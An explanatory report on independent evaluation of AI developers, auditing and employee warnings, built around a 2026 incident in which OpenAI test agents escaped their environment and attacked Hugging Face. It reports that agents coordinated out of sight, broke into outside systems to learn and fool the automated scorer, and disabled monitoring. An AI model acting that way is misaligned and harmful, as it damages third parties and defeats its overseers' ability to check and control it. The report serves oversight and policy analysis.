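Evaluators can tell a minister something new only if they have access to the model and the company's records, enough time to study them, freedom to publish, and an income that does not depend on the developer.

Evaluators usually need more than access to a finished model. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, another American nonprofit, warned in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results may reveal little about how a model behaves outside the exact settings of the test. To find out why a model misbehaved, METR wants to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI granted some of this access for METR's *Frontier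 Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, letting METR study their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning.

An evaluator's funding matters because the developer usually picks the evaluator. Suppose ten firms could assess a model and three of them would find a serious fault. If the developer hires one of the other seven, it will get an honest report that misses the fault. An evaluator that needs the next contract also has a reason not to find serious faults. METR avoids this by taking no funding from AI companies and no donations from frontier developers' employees, though it accepts large amounts of free computing from developers.

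### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment that was supposed to be sealed. Some of the tasks were impossible. Hundreds of agents found a way to communicate, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, mostly between 11 and 13 July. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether its own data was safe, before it knew that its agents were responsible.

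OpenAI published a 37-page report on 26 August, in which it admitted that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. But the report left out the instructions staff had given the agents and contained no examples of the real messages the agents had exchanged. Hugging Face, the victim, had already published a shorter account with code and evidence from its own systems, so in this case there was a source that OpenAI did not control.

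OpenAI had also invited outside investigators. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They worked from seven agreed questions, one of which OpenAI had added. They spoke with nine researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' main message board. They could not run the model that led the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down.

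They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Press accounts had said that the agents broke in to steal the answers to their test, but the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours. A regulator who believed the press accounts might tell developers to guard their answer keys better, which would do little about agents that try to deceive whoever is checking them.

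The extra visits mattered because OpenAI at first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. The investigators reported that this set was incomplete, and OpenAI later supplied 1,196 more, some of which overlapped with the first set. To check the larger set, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. If OpenAI had withheld the agents behind a fifth of the messages, about 20 of the 100 would have had no match. The investigators concluded that the agents in their set had written well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. But the copy of the board also came from OpenAI, so the check could not reveal messages missing from both the board and the transcripts.

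Nobody could have read all this material. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Even if each had only one million, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours per transcript and more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. They found mistakes in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them.

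The agreed scope left out several questions that a government would ask. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or planned fixes, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, or what the agents did after 13 July. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators could say whether the cuts were important, and said they had disclosed any important ones.

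Wijk and colleagues were unusually frank about a subtler pressure. They wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. They stood by their conclusions, but officials reading the report should bear in mind that the investigators hoped to be invited back.

### What officials did next

Fifteen states demanded answers from OpenAI that August. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office wrote in its announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model, when the company had only been using it internally. A mistake like that shows why officials need someone to establish the basic facts for them. The European Commission also questioned OpenAI, and its Scientific Panel contributed questions. The US Federal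 Trade Commission was investigating AI developers too, but Axios reported that its investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach.

California went furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in October and sued it on 16 November. He alleges that it misled the public about safety and that its testing is a public nuisance, and he wants a court to order changes. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem that every major developer had identified. No court has ruled on the claims (International Business Times UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026).

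The complaint puts the number of agents in the attack at about 700, the same figure the investigators gave. Bonta probably took it from them, unless OpenAI gave him the same number. There is much less reason to think that METR and Redwood caused the lawsuit, because Bonta had Hugging Face's account and OpenAI's own publications to work from, and by September he was examining both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

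According to the complaint, OpenAI also told his office that the company had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, a subject the investigators had agreed not to look into. These are OpenAI's own reports, not confirmed attacks, and it is unclear whether the subpoena produced them. But they bear directly on whether July was an isolated failure, and the state could ask about that without negotiating the scope first.

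According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta cites OpenAI's own report that its agents had managed to disable monitoring. Companies may voluntarily disclose less if their disclosures can be quoted in a complaint. That risk is a good reason to make disclosure compulsory, but not to avoid suing.

### The promise of employee-like access

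On 12 September Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". Both companies also endorsed editorial independence for the evaluators, but two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that as late as 5 October the companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. Anthropic said that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports.

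Anthropic announced its terms for METR on 15 October. Judging by Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, they come close to Anthropic's pledge. A month later, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table draws on Clubic's account and on *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a newsletter post by thezvi that quotes the parties' announcements.

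| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July and August | METR at Anthropic, from October | OpenAI's four assessors, from November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Data that OpenAI supplied and nine researchers, but not the main model | Much like an employee's, except customer data, legal advice and usually model architecture | Selected models, records and staff; no internal messages on Slack |
| Time | Six days | Six staff based at the company | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
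| Publication | OpenAI could remove anything non-public | No veto; redactions only in narrow categories set beforehand | OpenAI may request redactions; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Money | None from OpenAI, apart from free computing | METR takes none from developers | METR takes none; OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire |

An evaluator investigating an incident may need to ask engineers whether they noticed strange behaviour weeks earlier. At Anthropic, she can ask the person at the next desk, because the company encourages staff to treat her as a colleague. At OpenAI, a member of Apollo's team can freely question only people the company has approved, and she must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial with another engineer who approaches her. She can publish what an employee told her only if OpenAI formally confirms it or she has her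 own evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, she may say so and explain how that limits her conclusions.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objected that employees are the people who tell evaluators what they have missed. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. That may happen, and the access is already much better than reading a company's published safety report, but it is still not what Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that METR's task is narrower than the assessment METR had proposed.

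Anthropic's record is also mixed. The first embedded evaluator it named was Accenture, which it will pay and with which it already runs a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a developer while doing other significant business with it. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators it has not worked with. METR therefore seems to have won its freedom to publish partly through its reputation, and a new organisation could not expect the same terms.

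Even with good terms, six people may not be enough. Responding to Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs pointed out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners. Bank examiners also work for a public authority, and the bank cannot make them leave.

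So far, embedded evaluators have had a more visible influence on companies than on governments. METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to study OpenAI's internal monitoring from 21 July to 11 August. OpenAI says it has since fixed every weakness they found in its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary, and the evaluators could not reveal what OpenAI had cut. The White House accord of 29 September adopts the general idea by asking companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Amodei had made his pledge two weeks earlier, so he may have influenced the wording more than METR did.

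### Audits that companies cannot refuse

California's SB 53 requires large developers only to describe how they use outside assessors, while Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. A legal duty removes the main weakness of the voluntary arrangements, which is that the company can end them. It does not settle who picks the auditor or what the auditor may see. California's auditor registry will help with the choice of auditor only if the state can refuse or remove firms, because otherwise a developer can hire the most lenient firm on the list.

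Financial auditing had this problem. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year. Congress then barred auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit, and created a board that registers audit firms, inspects them and can punish them. Under a similar rule for AI, Anthropic would probably have to choose between using Accenture as an evaluator and having it as a business partner.

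Accountants can at least compare a company's books with agreed standards. AI researchers have not agreed on safety tests, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found no consensus on how to assess risks either. An AI auditor can therefore check whether a company follows its own safety rules more easily than whether those rules are adequate. Checking compliance is still worth doing, but none of OpenAI's four assessments covers it.

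Investigating an incident requires different powers from a yearly audit. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the version of the METR and Redwood report posted on the forum LessWrong, wanted investigators to have the access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash. The board can compel evidence and decides what it publishes. In return, US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, which gives airlines and manufacturers less reason to hide what went wrong. A similar body for AI would not have to worry, as METR did, about whether the company it investigated would invite it back.

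### What employees know

Employees may know about problems that outside evaluators would not think to ask about and that the company would rather keep quiet. OpenAI had promised 20 per cent of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems. When Jan Leike, the team's co-leader, resigned in May 2024, he said the team had been "struggling for compute", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. No test of OpenAI's models would have revealed this. That September, another former member of the team, William Saunders, told a US Senate subcommittee that for long periods hundreds of engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's security and stolen its most advanced models.

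Employees can also be wrong. An engineer sees only one part of a large company, and someone who has just resigned may have a grievance. Legislators could check Saunders's claim by asking OpenAI for its security records. That makes it more useful to them than a forecast that AI will kill everyone, which is much harder to check even if it comes from an insider.

Confidentiality agreements prevent many employees from giving the details others need to check their warnings. Owning shares can discourage employees from giving warnings at all. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI staff could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company, under the terms of their exit agreements. Daniel Kokotajlo gave up his shares so that he could speak, and OpenAI dropped the terms after the press exposed them. Shares without such terms have a milder effect, because their value still depends on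 the company's. An employee with $3 million in shares loses $300,000 if a new law cuts the company's value by 10 per cent.

This also makes a shareholder's warning more believable, since giving it may cost her money. In July 2026 employees of the leading developers published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to control the pace of AI development. It had more than 1,100 signatories at launch. Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, later counted 1,386 and guessed that they made up 8 to 10 per cent of all staff at frontier developers, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. The rest may disagree, may not have seen the letter or may have been afraid to sign. It is also unclear whether signing goes against the signatories' interests, because a limit that binds every developer could protect the companies already in front.

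The letter gained some support among executives. Amodei published his September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", shortly after a researcher, Jacob Coxon, left Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that Coxon left before his shares vested. His resignation caught lawmakers' attention, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), so employees clearly had access to them. But the Hugging Face breach had helped prompt the resignation and was also putting pressure on Amodei directly. Only Anthropic's internal discussions would show how much the staff changed his mind.

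The signatories had asked the government to act, but there is no sign that they changed federal policy. The government left the matter to their employers. The White House accord sets no limit on the pace of development, and President Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", as CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

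At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the breach. He wrote that OpenAI told him the reason was how he communicated with METR but gave no details, and that "talking to METR was my job", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). OpenAI said all three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it had not punished anyone for raising safety concerns, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

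Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published what the researchers did. Evaluation suffers either way, because an engineer who does not know what Korbak did wrong cannot know how to avoid it and will probably say less to the next evaluator. Balesni says that former colleagues have told him they are afraid to speak. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear is reasonable because OpenAI has kept the details secret.

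SB 53 would give little help to an engineer who took concerns to METR, because its whistleblower clause covers only reports to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. METR's staff don't belong to either group, even when they are working in the same building as the engineer.
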